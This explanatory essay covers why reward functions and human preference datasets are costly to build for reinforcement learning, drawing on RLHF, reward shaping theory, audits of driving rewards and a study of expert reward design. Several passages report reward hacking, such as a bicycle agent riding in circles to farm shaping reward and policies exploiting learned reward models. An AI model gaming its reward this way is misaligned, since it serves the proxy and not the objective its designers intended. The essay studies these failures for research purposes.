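# Why reward functions and preference datasets are costly to make, and how reward hacking complicates reward design

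## Rewards, preference labels and the argument that both are costly

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the *agent*, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number given to the agent during training that measures how well it did. Researchers have used this method to train simulated robots, the language models behind chatbots, and programs that play Go and Atari games. The rules of Go provide a natural reward, since a win can count as 1 and a loss as −1. Most tasks people want done have no built-in score, so someone has to supply one. A designer can write a formula that computes the reward, or can collect people's judgements of the agent's behaviour and fit a model to them. Both methods are often said to be expensive, and both can leave errors in the reward that the agent then learns to exploit.

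*Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) uses the hypothetical example of an agent that negotiates a salary for its user. The *state* of the negotiation at any moment consists of the offers so far, who made them and what the user earns now. The agent chooses an *action*, such as naming a figure, repeating its last figure, accepting or walking away. The employer's reply then moves the negotiation to a new state, which the agent can influence but not control. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training changes its parameters. A *reward function* R(s, a) assigns a number to taking action a in state s. An *episode* is one whole negotiation, from the opening offer to a deal or a breakdown.

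Training maximises the *return*, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode, often with later rewards discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, ten points delayed by three rounds count for 10 × 0.9³, or about 7.3, so a low γ favours early settlement. A typical training algorithm runs many negotiations, usually against a simulated employer, and raises the probability of the actions that led to above-average returns. If the reward comes only at the end, when the deal succeeds or fails, it is *sparse*, and the algorithm must use one final number to work out which of forty moves deserved credit. A *dense* reward arrives at most steps and gives more guidance.

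Rewards are the only information about the user that reaches the policy. The *intended objective* is what the user wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. The designer trains the agent on a *proxy reward*, which stands in for that objective, and the agent learns whatever policy scores well on the proxy.

### A formula written by hand

The obvious first formula for the salary agent's reward is the agreed raise in thousands of pounds, or zero if the talks fail. It is short and anyone can check it, but it leaves out most of what a particular user might care about. For example, a new hire who has to work with this manager for years would give up some money to keep the conversation friendly, but the formula has no term for friendliness.

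Suppose the reward gives one point per £1,000 of salary gained, and the designer subtracts half a point for each counter-offer, assuming that haggling uses up goodwill. A policy that wins £6,000 after four counter-offers then scores 4, and a policy that wins £5,000 after one scores 4.5. If the penalty is 0.2 instead, the scores become 5.2 and 4.8, and the tougher policy ranks first. The ranking reverses at a penalty of one third, so in choosing a penalty the designer implicitly claims to know whether the goodwill lost with each counter-offer is worth more or less than £333 of salary to this user. Few people could give that figure for themselves. The number of counter-offers is also only a proxy for lost goodwill, since an agent can use it all up with a single rude ultimatum.

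### A reward model fitted to comparisons

The alternative is to show people examples of behaviour and ask which they like better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled this idea up to deep neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. For each pair, they marked the better clip, called the two equal, or said they could not compare them. Each judgement is a *preference label*. A second network, the *reward model*, learned to predict the labels, and its output served as the reward for training the policy.

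The link between comparisons and a numerical reward is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Give each behaviour a score r. The model then predicts that a person will prefer A to B with probability

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A and B are two transcripts of a salary negotiation with equal scores, the model predicts that people will choose A 50% of the time. The prediction rises to 73% if A scores 1 point higher than B, 88% if it scores 2 points higher, and 95% if it scores 3 points higher. Christiano and colleagues compared this with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates how likely one is to beat the other. For video clips, they defined r as the sum of the predicted rewards over the clip.

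Fitting means adjusting the reward model until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. For each comparison, the algorithm computes −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the person's choice, and it changes the network to reduce the total. If the model gave A a 73% chance, the penalty is 0.31 when the person chose A and 1.31 when they chose B. Predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, and the zero point of a learned reward is arbitrary. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for carelessness by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This caps the predicted probability at 95%, however large the gap in scores, so a contractor's occasional mistakes distort the fit less.

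For language models, the procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes four steps: annotators rank a model's answers, the rankings are combined where several people judged the same answers, a reward model is trained on them to score any answer, and the language model is trained to produce answers that score higher. RLHF is appealing because people can often recognise a good answer even when they could not write one themselves or write a rule that defines one.

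The Bradley–Terry model assumes that a single scale underlies the choices. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on RLHF, Lambert listed what this one number has to reflect in practice: helpfulness, honesty, tone, length, the annotator's culture and even the layout of the labelling screen. He added that preferences shift with context and can be cyclic. Suppose a user prefers transcript A to B, B to C and C to A, each time with 73% probability. The model would need r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A) all to equal 1, but these differences always add up to zero. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit gives all three transcripts the same score, so the reward model learns nothing from the user's consistent pattern of choices.

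### The argument that neither route is practical

Kwon and colleagues called writing reward functions and collecting preference labels "challenging and impractical for different reasons", which they gave in one paragraph of their introduction. They proposed instead that a language model produce the reward from a user's description or a few examples. Their experiments mostly test this proposal. Each of their reasons for calling the two methods impractical could be true or false independently of the others, so each needs its own evidence.

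Kwon and colleagues began with the claim that a reward function is an unintuitive way to state a preference. A mother fighting for a livable wage may want a stubborn negotiator while a new hire wants a versatile one, and it is not obvious how to turn "versatile" into a formula. Yet to grade their agents on a bargaining game about books, hats and balls, they defined a versatile negotiator as one that never makes the same proposal twice. That rule took one line to write, but it may not capture what a new hire means, since an agent that asks for £50,000, then £50,001, then £50,002 satisfies it. Their premise should therefore be read as a claim about how faithfully a formula captures a preference. Testing it would mean asking people to write rewards for their own wishes, training agents on those rewards, and letting the same people judge the behaviour. The hours they spent and the number of attempts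 would matter as much as the final verdict. Christiano and colleagues offered weaker evidence. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about an hour of human feedback and remarked that it was unclear how to hand-engineer a reward for it. Their remark is useful testimony from competent people that a formula is hard to find, but they did not measure how hard.

Kwon and colleagues next described balancing several aims as notoriously difficult because agents are susceptible to *reward hacking*, meaning that they gain proxy reward through behaviour that fails the intended objective. But the two problems can occur separately. It is hard to decide how much reward the £333 counter-offer should earn even if no agent ever exploits a mistake in that decision, and a reward with only one aim can also contain an exploitable mistake. An experimenter could test whether reward hacking contributes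 to the difficulty by training weak and strong agents on the same slightly wrong trade-off and comparing the results against the intended objective. If the strong agents score better on the proxy but do worse on the intended objective, exploitation is part of what makes balancing hard. If all the agents fail alike, the difficulty lies in choosing the weights. The paragraph also links reward hacking only to hand-written formulas, which seems too narrow. Christiano and colleagues had to keep collecting new comparisons during training to prevent the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

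Kwon and colleagues argued against using labels because one example is not enough, capturing the nuances of different users takes large amounts of labelled data, and such data is costly. The total cost is the number of labels a reward model needs multiplied by the price of a label good enough to keep. The paper provides some evidence about the number, since a conventional model needed hundreds more labelled negotiations to match the language model's accuracy. For the price, it only cites a 2016 survey of learning from crowdsourced labels. That citation offers little support, because Sheng and Zhang, two of the survey's three authors, wrote in *Machine Learning with Crowdsourcing* (2019) that crowdsourcing supplies labels at *low* cost and that the trouble is their imperfection. Imperfect labels could still be costly if a buyer has to pay for several judgements of each item and discard some,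 but someone would need to show that the total is high.

Preference labels are cheap for some tasks. In their simulated robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues collected 700 comparisons at three to five seconds each, or 35 to 58 minutes of one person's time. Lambert, by contrast, put a typical contract for human data at about $500,000, with much of the first batches thrown out. The claim that preference data is expensive has become standard, and *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) both make it. Supporting it requires prices for preference labels specifically, broken down by task.

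The last premise is that neither a reward formula nor a preference dataset carries over to users with other aims, so the designer must redesign the formula or collect new data. The salary example makes this plausible, because the mother and the new hire could read the same two transcripts and choose opposite ones. If each is 73% sure and their labels are pooled in equal numbers, the labels split evenly and the Bradley–Terry model scores the two transcripts the same. But how much work a new user creates depends on how the users differ. If they disagree only about how much to penalize a counter-offer, the designer changes one number in the formula. To test the premise, a study would measure how well a reward built for one population predicts the choices of another, then count the hours or labels needed to close the gap.

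### Four kinds of cost

In these premises, "costly" refers to at least four kinds of cost, and a method that reduces one may increase another.

*Expert time* is the hours that people who understand the task or the training method spend writing and revising formulas, drafting instructions for annotators and looking at what the trained agent does. Money does not always buy more of it. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) compares ways of labelling opinions in text. Crowdworkers finished each study within two days, at about £0.41 for an example with three labels, but large-scale expert annotation was limited by the availability of experts.

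*Labelling* costs are what a developer pays for ordinary judgements, and they depend on the question. Hate-speech labels for TikTok comments cost 8.3 cents each in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026). In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimated that a preference between two answers in a conversation costs $1.30 to $1.55, by dividing an earlier project's payments to crowdworkers by the number of samples. Their estimate covers only the annotators' labour, not the expert time spent on the instructions.

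*Computation* costs money, both for training runs and for any labels that a language model produces in place of a person. Banerjee and colleagues put the cost of a synthetic preference sample at one to two cents. The training runs can cost more, since a designer often learns what is wrong with a reward only by training an agent on it, and every correction then requires another run. A reward model reduces the labelling needed but uses more computation. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that a person could not score the hundreds or thousands of hours of experience that an agent needs, so they had people judge under 1% of it and used a network to score the rest.

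No budget lists the *damage from an undetected error* in advance. If the salary agent's reward omits goodwill, the user finds out when the employer withdraws the offer. Errors can enter through labels as easily as through a formula. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argued that annotators often answer without having a settled opinion. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority judgment about harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. That figure alone doesn't show which majority was right, and a reward model fitted to either one would train without any sign of trouble.

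## Turning a goal into a reward function

Before training, a designer who writes a reward function by hand must decide whether to reward the agent only for success or also for progress, and how much each consequence of its behaviour should count. The designer must also choose the form of the reward, because a sum of rewards for individual actions cannot represent every goal.

### Paying only for success

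The simplest reward gives 1 point for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else. If the test for success is right, the agent can score only by doing what the designer wanted. But an untrained agent rarely succeeds. Suppose a task needs 20 correct decisions in a row, and the agent starts by choosing at random between two options each time. It will succeed about once in a million attempts. Every failed attempt scores zero, so the reward does not distinguish an attempt that failed at the last step from one that failed at the first.

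The usual response is *reward shaping*, which means adding rewards for intermediate progress. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between using reward to define a task and using it as "bread crumbs" that help the agent learn the task. Training maximises the total reward, so an agent that collects enough reward for intermediate progress has no reason to finish the task.

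Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. To speed up learning, they rewarded it for getting closer to the goal but did not penalise it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles.

Riding in circles can earn an agent more than reaching its goal. Suppose the goal is 1,000 metres away, and the agent gets 1 point for each metre it moves closer, loses nothing for moving away, and gets 100 points for arriving. Riding straight there earns 1,100 points and ends the episode. If the agent instead rides in a circle 20 metres across, far from the goal, each lap takes it about 20 metres closer and then 20 metres back, earning about 20 points. After 56 laps, or about 3.5 kilometres, it has about 1,120 points and can keep going. If the prize for arriving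 were 10,000 points, circling would still earn more after 551 laps. Heavy discounting would favour the straight ride, which earns points faster, but it would also make a prize 1,000 metres away almost worthless.

### Shaping with a potential function

The obvious repair is to charge 1 point for each metre the bicycle moves away, so that a lap earns nothing overall. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the general version of this repair. The designer chooses a *potential function* Φ, which assigns a number to each state according to how promising it looks. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

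F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted sum of these extra rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Every intermediate term, such as γΦ(s₁), appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the designer sets Φ to zero in every state where an episode can end, including when the bicycle falls over, this leaves −Φ(s₀). The agent does not choose its starting state, so shaping adds the same constant to the return of every policy and leaves their ranking unchanged.

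Because of the discount factor in the formula, a bicycle can receive points for standing still, but shaping gives it no advantage over a bicycle that rides to the goal. Let Φ be minus the distance to the goal in metres, and let γ be 0.99. A bicycle that stands still 1,000 metres from the goal receives 0.99 × (−1,000) + 1,000 = 10 points at every step. If it stands there forever, its discounted total is 10 / (1 − 0.99) = 1,000 points. A bicycle that rides to the goal from the same place also collects exactly 1,000 discounted points from shaping, plus the reward for arriving.

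Ng and colleagues also proved that any added reward without this form can make a bad policy optimal in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment. They traced several well-known shaping bugs to such rewards. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extended the result by identifying every change to a reward that preserves its optimal policies.

This guarantee that the best policy stays the same does not ensure that training finds it faster, which is the purpose of shaping. The ideal potential for a state would be the return that the best policy earns from there. The original and shaping rewards would then add up to zero on average for the best action in any state and to less than zero for every worse action, so the agent would only have to look one step ahead. But a designer who knew those returns would already have solved the task. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based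 Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an agent without shaping that starts with the potential added to its estimate of each action's value. The potential therefore gives the agent prior knowledge, and it helps only as much as that knowledge is correct.

Designers usually have only rough heuristics for shaping rewards. Ng and colleagues described how to build potentials from distance to the goal or from subgoals. Distance works well on an open plain. But if a river runs in front of the goal and the only bridge is 300 metres behind the start, the agent is penalised for every metre of the correct route until it reaches the bridge. The best policy is still to cross the bridge, but the agent may take longer to find it than it would with no shaping. Subgoals would solve this if the designer knew where the bridge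 was. More than two decades after Ng and colleagues' paper, Jeon, Heim and colleagues still described designing and tuning the reward as often the main challenge in getting reinforcement learning to work, in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*.

### Deciding how much each outcome counts

A reward function for driving has to balance many more terms than the two in the salary agent's formula. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) lists progress towards the destination, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside the car. A designer has to measure each of these and combine them into one number.

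To see how researchers had turned goals into reward functions, Knox and colleagues examined 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to autonomous driving. They included every such paper they could find from top robotics and machine learning venues, and some from respected venues that specialise in driving. They studied ten of the papers closely and wrote to the researchers to fill in missing details. Then they applied eight sanity checks.

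| Check | What counts as a failure | What Knox and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | The reward encourages a style of driving, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19 papers clearly used shaping; 8 of these were among the ten they studied closely, and none of the 8 discussed a guarantee |
| 2. Preference ordering | The worse of two trips gets the higher return | 7 of 9 reward functions failed |
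| 3. Risk tolerance | The reward favours driving at a crash rate people would reject | 9 of 9 failed |
| 4. Learnable loopholes | Trained agents behave badly in a way the reward encourages | No blatant cases, one mild case |
| 5. Missing attributes | The reward ignores an outcome that matters | 10 of 10 failed |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same outcome | They gave no count |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | The designer adjusts the reward until the trained agent looks good | 8 of 8 research teams that described their process |
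| 8. Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the reward, discount factor, ending conditions or time step | 9 of 10 failed |

Knox and colleagues treated a failure on checks 1 to 5 as a flaw in the reward and a failure on checks 6 to 8 as a warning. Some of their counts depend on judgement, and they called their test for missing attributes highly subjective because nobody has agreed on a complete list of what a driving reward should contain. Their examples of shaping are easier to assess. One paper penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving over to give an erratic pedestrian more room. Another rewarded a racing car for staying near the middle of the track, and the researchers who trained it reported that it did so even where this was not the best line. This is the mild loophole in the table.

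The preference check compares two imaginary trips, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would choose the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions give the crash a higher return. CARLA, an open driving simulator, came with a reward that gives 1 point per metre of progress and, as Knox and colleagues describe it, subtracts 0.00002 points for a collision that does total damage. They calculated that on a one-kilometre route, the parked car scores 0, the car that crashes halfway scores 501 and the car that arrives scores 1,003. Nearly all of an agent's incentive to avoid crashing under this reward comes from the points it would lose for the second half of the trip.

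The risk check asks how often a car could crash before it would do better to stay parked. Suppose a successful trip scores +10, a crash scores −5 and staying parked scores 0. If a trip succeeds with probability p, driving and parking have the same expected return when

10p − 5(1 − p) = 0

which gives p = 1/3. An agent that maximises this reward will drive whenever more than one trip in three succeeds, so it will put up with almost two crashes for every arrival. A designer who wanted it to stay parked unless 999 trips in 1,000 succeeded would need a crash penalty of 9,990.

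In an appendix, Knox and colleagues did the same calculation for a reward that Isele and colleagues published in 2018 for crossing intersections. The agent loses 0.01 points every 0.2 seconds, loses 10 points for a collision and gains 1 point for getting across. Knox and colleagues assumed that a successful crossing takes four seconds, that a crash happens after two, and that a parked car waits until the 20-second time limit. The returns are then

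- success: 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.8
- crash: −10 − 10 × 0.01 = −10.1
- parked: −100 × 0.01 = −1

and the break-even probability of success is

p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) ≈ 0.835

Under this reward, the agent does better by driving than by waiting even if it crashes on nearly one crossing in six. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so that is a collision every 110 metres. Lowering the break-even rate to one crash in 10,000 crossings would require raising the collision penalty from 10 to about 18,000.

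Isele and colleagues' reward was one of the two that passed the preference check. Knox and colleagues estimated that even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 would score higher by driving than by staying parked. Real-world standards do not apply to one of the nine, which was for a racing video game. The calculations are based on the reward formulas and do not show how often the trained cars crashed. Under most of these rewards, an agent that can drive safely still earns more by doing so. The danger arises when it cannot, because it then earns more by driving badly than by not driving.

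Designers have a reason to keep collision penalties low during training. A new agent crashes on most of its trips, so with a penalty of 18,000 it would correctly learn not to drive, and it might stay parked and never improve. Knox and colleagues replied that designers can start with a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves. Both methods require someone to decide the true value first. The research teams that described their process had instead adjusted the weights until the agent drove acceptably, which confuses how bad a crash is with how large a penalty the agent can learn under.

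A designer also has to define the reward function's terms before choosing their weights, and a natural definition can have a flaw that no weight corrects. Knox and colleagues considered measuring progress as the fraction of the route the car has covered. A taxi that always drops its passengers halfway would average 0.5, and so would a taxi that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Knox and colleagues said they would prefer the second taxi for their own commutes. Doubling the weight on progress would double both scores and leave them equal.

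They suggested expressing every term in money, so that the terms can be added without further weights. The US Department of Transportation already did this for deaths in 2020, when it valued preventing one at $11.6 million in comparing small changes in risk. At that price, a manoeuvre that adds a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone has to save at least $11.60 in time and fuel. Other outcomes have no official price. Abel and colleagues quoted an earlier remark about how hard it is to put "a meaningful dollar figure" on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. Passengers, pedestrians, manufacturers and regulators may also want different prices for the same outcome, and the right balance can vary by region.

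*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive framework for validating a driving reward apart from the checks by Knox and colleagues, and argued that those are difficult to apply by hand. The difficulty varies between checks. Comparing the rewards for a crash and a parked car takes a few lines of arithmetic, but checking for loopholes before training requires imagining behaviour that nobody has seen yet, which is close to impossible in a setting as varied as traffic.

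### Goals that no such reward can express

Even a designer who knows exactly which behaviour is acceptable may be unable to write a reward function for it. Most reward functions are *Markov*, which means that each reward depends on the current state and action and not on what happened earlier. Abel and colleagues asked which tasks a Markov reward can express. Under their main definition, a reward expresses a task if all the acceptable policies share the highest return and every other policy gets less. One of their counterexamples is a grid on which an agent should pick north, south, east or west and always move that way. If the state is just the agent's position, no Markov reward puts the four acceptable policies above all the others.

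A smaller version of the problem, close to another of their counterexamples, has a short proof. Suppose the salary negotiation lasts two rounds, the agent can be firm or friendly in each, and the state records only which round it is. The user doesn't mind which tone the agent takes as long as it is consistent. Let being firm earn w points in round one and y in round two, and let being friendly earn x and z. The four policies then have these returns:

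| Round one | Round two | Return | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | Firm | w + y | Yes |
| Friendly | Friendly | x + z | Yes |
| Firm | Friendly | w + z | No |
| Friendly | Firm | x + y | No |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to w + x + y + z, and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. So the designer cannot pick numbers that make both acceptable policies score higher than both unacceptable ones. Discounting the second round only rescales y and z, so the same argument applies.

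To see how common it is for a task to have no reward function that can express it, Abel and colleagues generated small environments, most with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no reward function that could express them. The share that a reward function could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets of policies may not resemble the tasks people care about, so this experiment does not show how often designers would meet this problem in practice.

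Abel and colleagues also found an efficient algorithm that constructs a suitable reward function or determines that none exists. They tested it in a small grid world with a goal and a fire, where the agent sometimes slips sideways. The policies the designer considered acceptable were very cautious near the fire. An agent trained on the constructed reward quickly learned one of them, while the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire led to slightly different behaviour. But the algorithm needs the acceptable policies as its input, and a designer who could identify them would have little need to train an agent. Identifying them also gets harder as the number of states grows. With three actions, the number of policies that always choose the same action in a given state rises from 81 for four states to about 3.5 billion for 20.

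Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, found that a single Markov reward cannot express most tasks in three classes: tasks with several objectives, risk-sensitive tasks, and *modal* tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. For each class, they derived the exact conditions under which a single Markov reward is enough.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple risk-sensitive case. The agent first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses whether to add 0 or 1. Suppose the user wants a high average total with little variation, and scores each policy by the mean of its total minus three times the variance. A policy that always adds 1 ends with 1 or 2, so it has a mean of 1.5, a variance of 0.25 and a score of 0.75. A policy that adds 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1 always ends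 with 1, so its variance is zero and its score is 1. The second policy is better, but it requires the agent to remember the first number. If the state doesn't include that number, no Markov reward can single out this policy, because under any Markov reward some policy without memory does at least as well as every other.

### The reward hypothesis and a larger state

These results seem to contradict Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, which holds that all goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Bowling and colleagues worked out which goals this is true of. They treated a goal as a set of preferences between gambles over *histories*, which are full records of what happened and what the agent did. They proved that a Markov reward, with a discount that may vary from step to step, can represent these preferences exactly when the preferences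 satisfy five axioms.

Four of the axioms come from the standard theory of expected utility:

- *Completeness*: the person can compare any two gambles, even if only to call them equally good.
- *Transitivity*: the preferences contain no cycles.
- *Independence*: if A is better than B, then a coin flip between A and C is better than the same coin flip between B and C.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C in value, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

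Bowling and colleagues added a fifth axiom, which concerns time. Putting the same experience in front of two histories may weaken the preference between them but cannot reverse it. How much the preference weakens determines the discount factor for that experience.

Each awkward goal violates one of the axioms. Wanting a consistent tone violates the fifth, because whether a firm second round is better than a friendly one depends on the tone of the first. Cyclic preferences, which the Bradley–Terry model cannot represent, violate transitivity. The break-even calculation for driving by Knox and colleagues assumes continuity. If a designer holds that no saving of time justifies any added chance of a fatal crash, continuity fails, so no break-even probability exists and no finite collision penalty can represent the rule.

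A designer can keep such a rule by using more than one reward. One option is to maximise one reward subject to a limit on another, and Bowling and colleagues showed that goals of this kind can violate both independence and continuity. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proved that several Markov rewards used together can pick out any set of policies, provided each policy always chooses the same action in a given state. The designer must then write several reward functions and needs a training method that can handle them.

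The other reply is to keep one reward and enlarge the state. If the state in the second round also records the tone of the first, the designer can give 1 point for matching it, which solves the problem of the consistent negotiator. Recording the random payoff in the state does the same for the risk-averse user. Bowling and colleagues showed that if the reward may depend on the entire history, the four standard axioms are enough, because the designer can give the agent a reward at each step equal to the change in the overall value of the history so far.

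This weakens the impossibility results considerably, but it also greatly increases the number of states. With five possible moves in each of ten rounds, there are nearly ten million histories, and Abel and colleagues doubted that a reward defined on histories is reasonable to learn from. In practice, a designer would add only a few facts to the state and would have to guess which ones the goal depends on. For example, a designer who had not realised that the user cared about a consistent tone would have no reason to record tone in the state.

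Bowling and colleagues also provided an efficient procedure for turning preferences that satisfy all five axioms into a reward. It assumes that the designer can already say which of any two gambles over histories is better. For a car, that includes saying how many late arrivals are as bad as one collision, a question the research teams in the driving survey had settled by adjusting weights. The designer also needs to know in advance where the agent will operate, because Abel and colleagues proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

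## How experts write rewards by trial and error

The teams in the driving survey found their weights by trial and error, and most other reward designers seem to do the same. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners from two large companies and two American universities who had all designed a reward function in the past year. Twenty-two of them (92%) had used trial and error to refine their most recent reward function.

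A designer usually guesses a reward function, trains an agent on it, watches what the agent does, adjusts the reward and repeats. Fifteen of the 24 practitioners had started with a reward function someone else had written. Eighteen judged their rewards by watching the trained agent, while only two scored example *trajectories*, records of what an agent did over an episode. Thirteen had changed the reward because the agent stopped improving too early, and seven because it had found a loophole.

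### The price of the loop

The cost of this process is roughly

candidate rewards × runs per candidate × cost of one run + expert time

A designer needs several training runs for each candidate reward because training involves chance. Two agents trained with the same reward can behave very differently if they have different *random seeds*, the numbers that determine every random choice during training.

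Even in a toy problem, total training time grows quickly with the number of candidate rewards and runs. Booth and colleagues trained agents in a small grid world on a single computer. One run took about three minutes with the fastest of their neural-network algorithms, seven with the middle one, and eight and a half with the slowest. At seven minutes a run, testing four candidate rewards with ten seeds each would take about 4.6 hours, and testing 5,196 candidates the same way would take about 250 days. A designer with less time has to compare candidates on one or two runs each, and may keep a reward only because its agent was lucky. Each round of testing also takes more of the expert's time.

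### Rewards that suit one algorithm

The grid world was a version of *Hungry Thirsty*, an existing test problem. Food and water lie in two corners of a small grid with some internal walls. An episode lasts 200 steps, and at each step the agent moves one square, eats or drinks. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only at the food and only when not thirsty. Drinking removes its thirst, which then has a 10% chance of returning at each step. The intended objective is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry, so the agent should drink, walk to the food, eat until it gets thirsty and walk back to the water.

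A reward function for this problem consists of four numbers, which are the rewards for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither, in that order. The reward function [0, 0, 1, 1] matches the objective exactly.

Booth and colleagues asked whether a reward that works well with one training algorithm, or one choice of settings, also works with others. They call a reward that doesn't *overfitted*, like a model that fits its training data but fails on new data. They built rewards from nine values between −1 and 1, dropped many that plainly favoured drinking for ever, and kept 5,196. They trained ten agents on each reward with a simple algorithm called Q-learning, and repeated this for three discount factors and two *learning rates*, which control how much each new experience changes the agent's estimates.

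The reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] shows how large the effect can be. Over 2,000 training episodes, or 400,000 steps, agents with a discount factor of 0.8 spent about 94,000 steps not hungry, while agents with a discount factor of 0.99 spent only about 13,000. Both figures are averages over 1,000 repeats, so chance does not explain the gap.

To see how common this was, Booth and colleagues ranked all 5,196 rewards by their results under each setting and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The values ranged from 0.04 to 0.12. At 0.12, two rankings agree on the order of about 56 in every 100 pairs of rewards, compared with 50 expected by chance.

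These correlations probably overstate the problem. Each ranking used only ten runs per reward, so repeating the same setting would also have produced a somewhat different order. Changing the discount factor also changes the return that the agent maximises, so a reward that expresses the objective at 0.99 may not express it at 0.5, whatever the algorithm. Changing the learning rate does not alter that return, and the correlation in that case was still only 0.11.

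A reward that works well with one algorithm may work poorly with another. Booth and colleagues tested 107 hand-written rewards with Q-learning and three neural-network algorithms, DDQN, PPO and A2C. For five of the six pairs of algorithms, the correlation in how well the rewards performed was between −0.08 and 0.13. For the sixth pair, PPO and A2C, it was 0.25. In the most extreme case, the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] gave 232,055 steps without hunger out of a million under DDQN and 107 under A2C. When they repeated this comparison 30 times, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, so the difference remained but was smaller than the original ten runs had suggested. For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was [0, 0, 1, 1], which is the objective written directly as a reward.

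If a reward works with only one algorithm, a team that changes its algorithm may have to repeat the search for a reward. Comparisons between two algorithms are also unfair if the reward was tuned for one of them. Booth and colleagues therefore recommended defining the reward twice, once to state the objective and once as an adjustable setting that helps a particular algorithm learn.

### Thirty experts and four numbers

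In a second experiment, Booth and colleagues gave 30 people an hour each to solve Hungry Thirsty. The participants came from four American research universities and included 17 PhD students and seven advanced undergraduates. Anyone who had passed an in-depth course that covered reinforcement learning could qualify, so "expert" is used broadly here. Each participant chose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, trained at least three agents, and submitted the best combination. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average. All but one added rewards for intermediate progress, although every available algorithm could learn from the reward [0, 0, 1, 1].

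Sixteen of the 30 participants (53%) submitted a reward that did not encode the task. Booth and colleagues checked this by computing the best policy for each participant's reward and discount factor, then testing whether it kept the agent fed as well as the best policy for [0, 0, 1, 1]. This test does not depend on luck in training, so a failure means that the reward and discount factor themselves were wrong.

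Most of the failures depended on the layout. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. The program chose the corners at random for each new agent, and four of the 12 possible layouts use opposite corners. A participant who trained three agents therefore had about a 30% chance of never seeing an opposite-corner layout, and so of missing any error that appeared only there.

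Booth and colleagues also reported that 68% of experts overfitted their rewards. This figure covers only the 22 participants who tried more than one reward and submitted one that was valid in the easier layouts. Of these, 15 overfitted, and they make up half of all 30 participants. The criterion for overfitting was also easy to meet. Booth and colleagues retrained every reward that each participant had tried, using standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C instead of the participant's own algorithm. They counted a submission as overfitted if any discarded reward beat it by 20,000 steps over 5,000 episodes, or four steps per episode, under any of the three algorithms.

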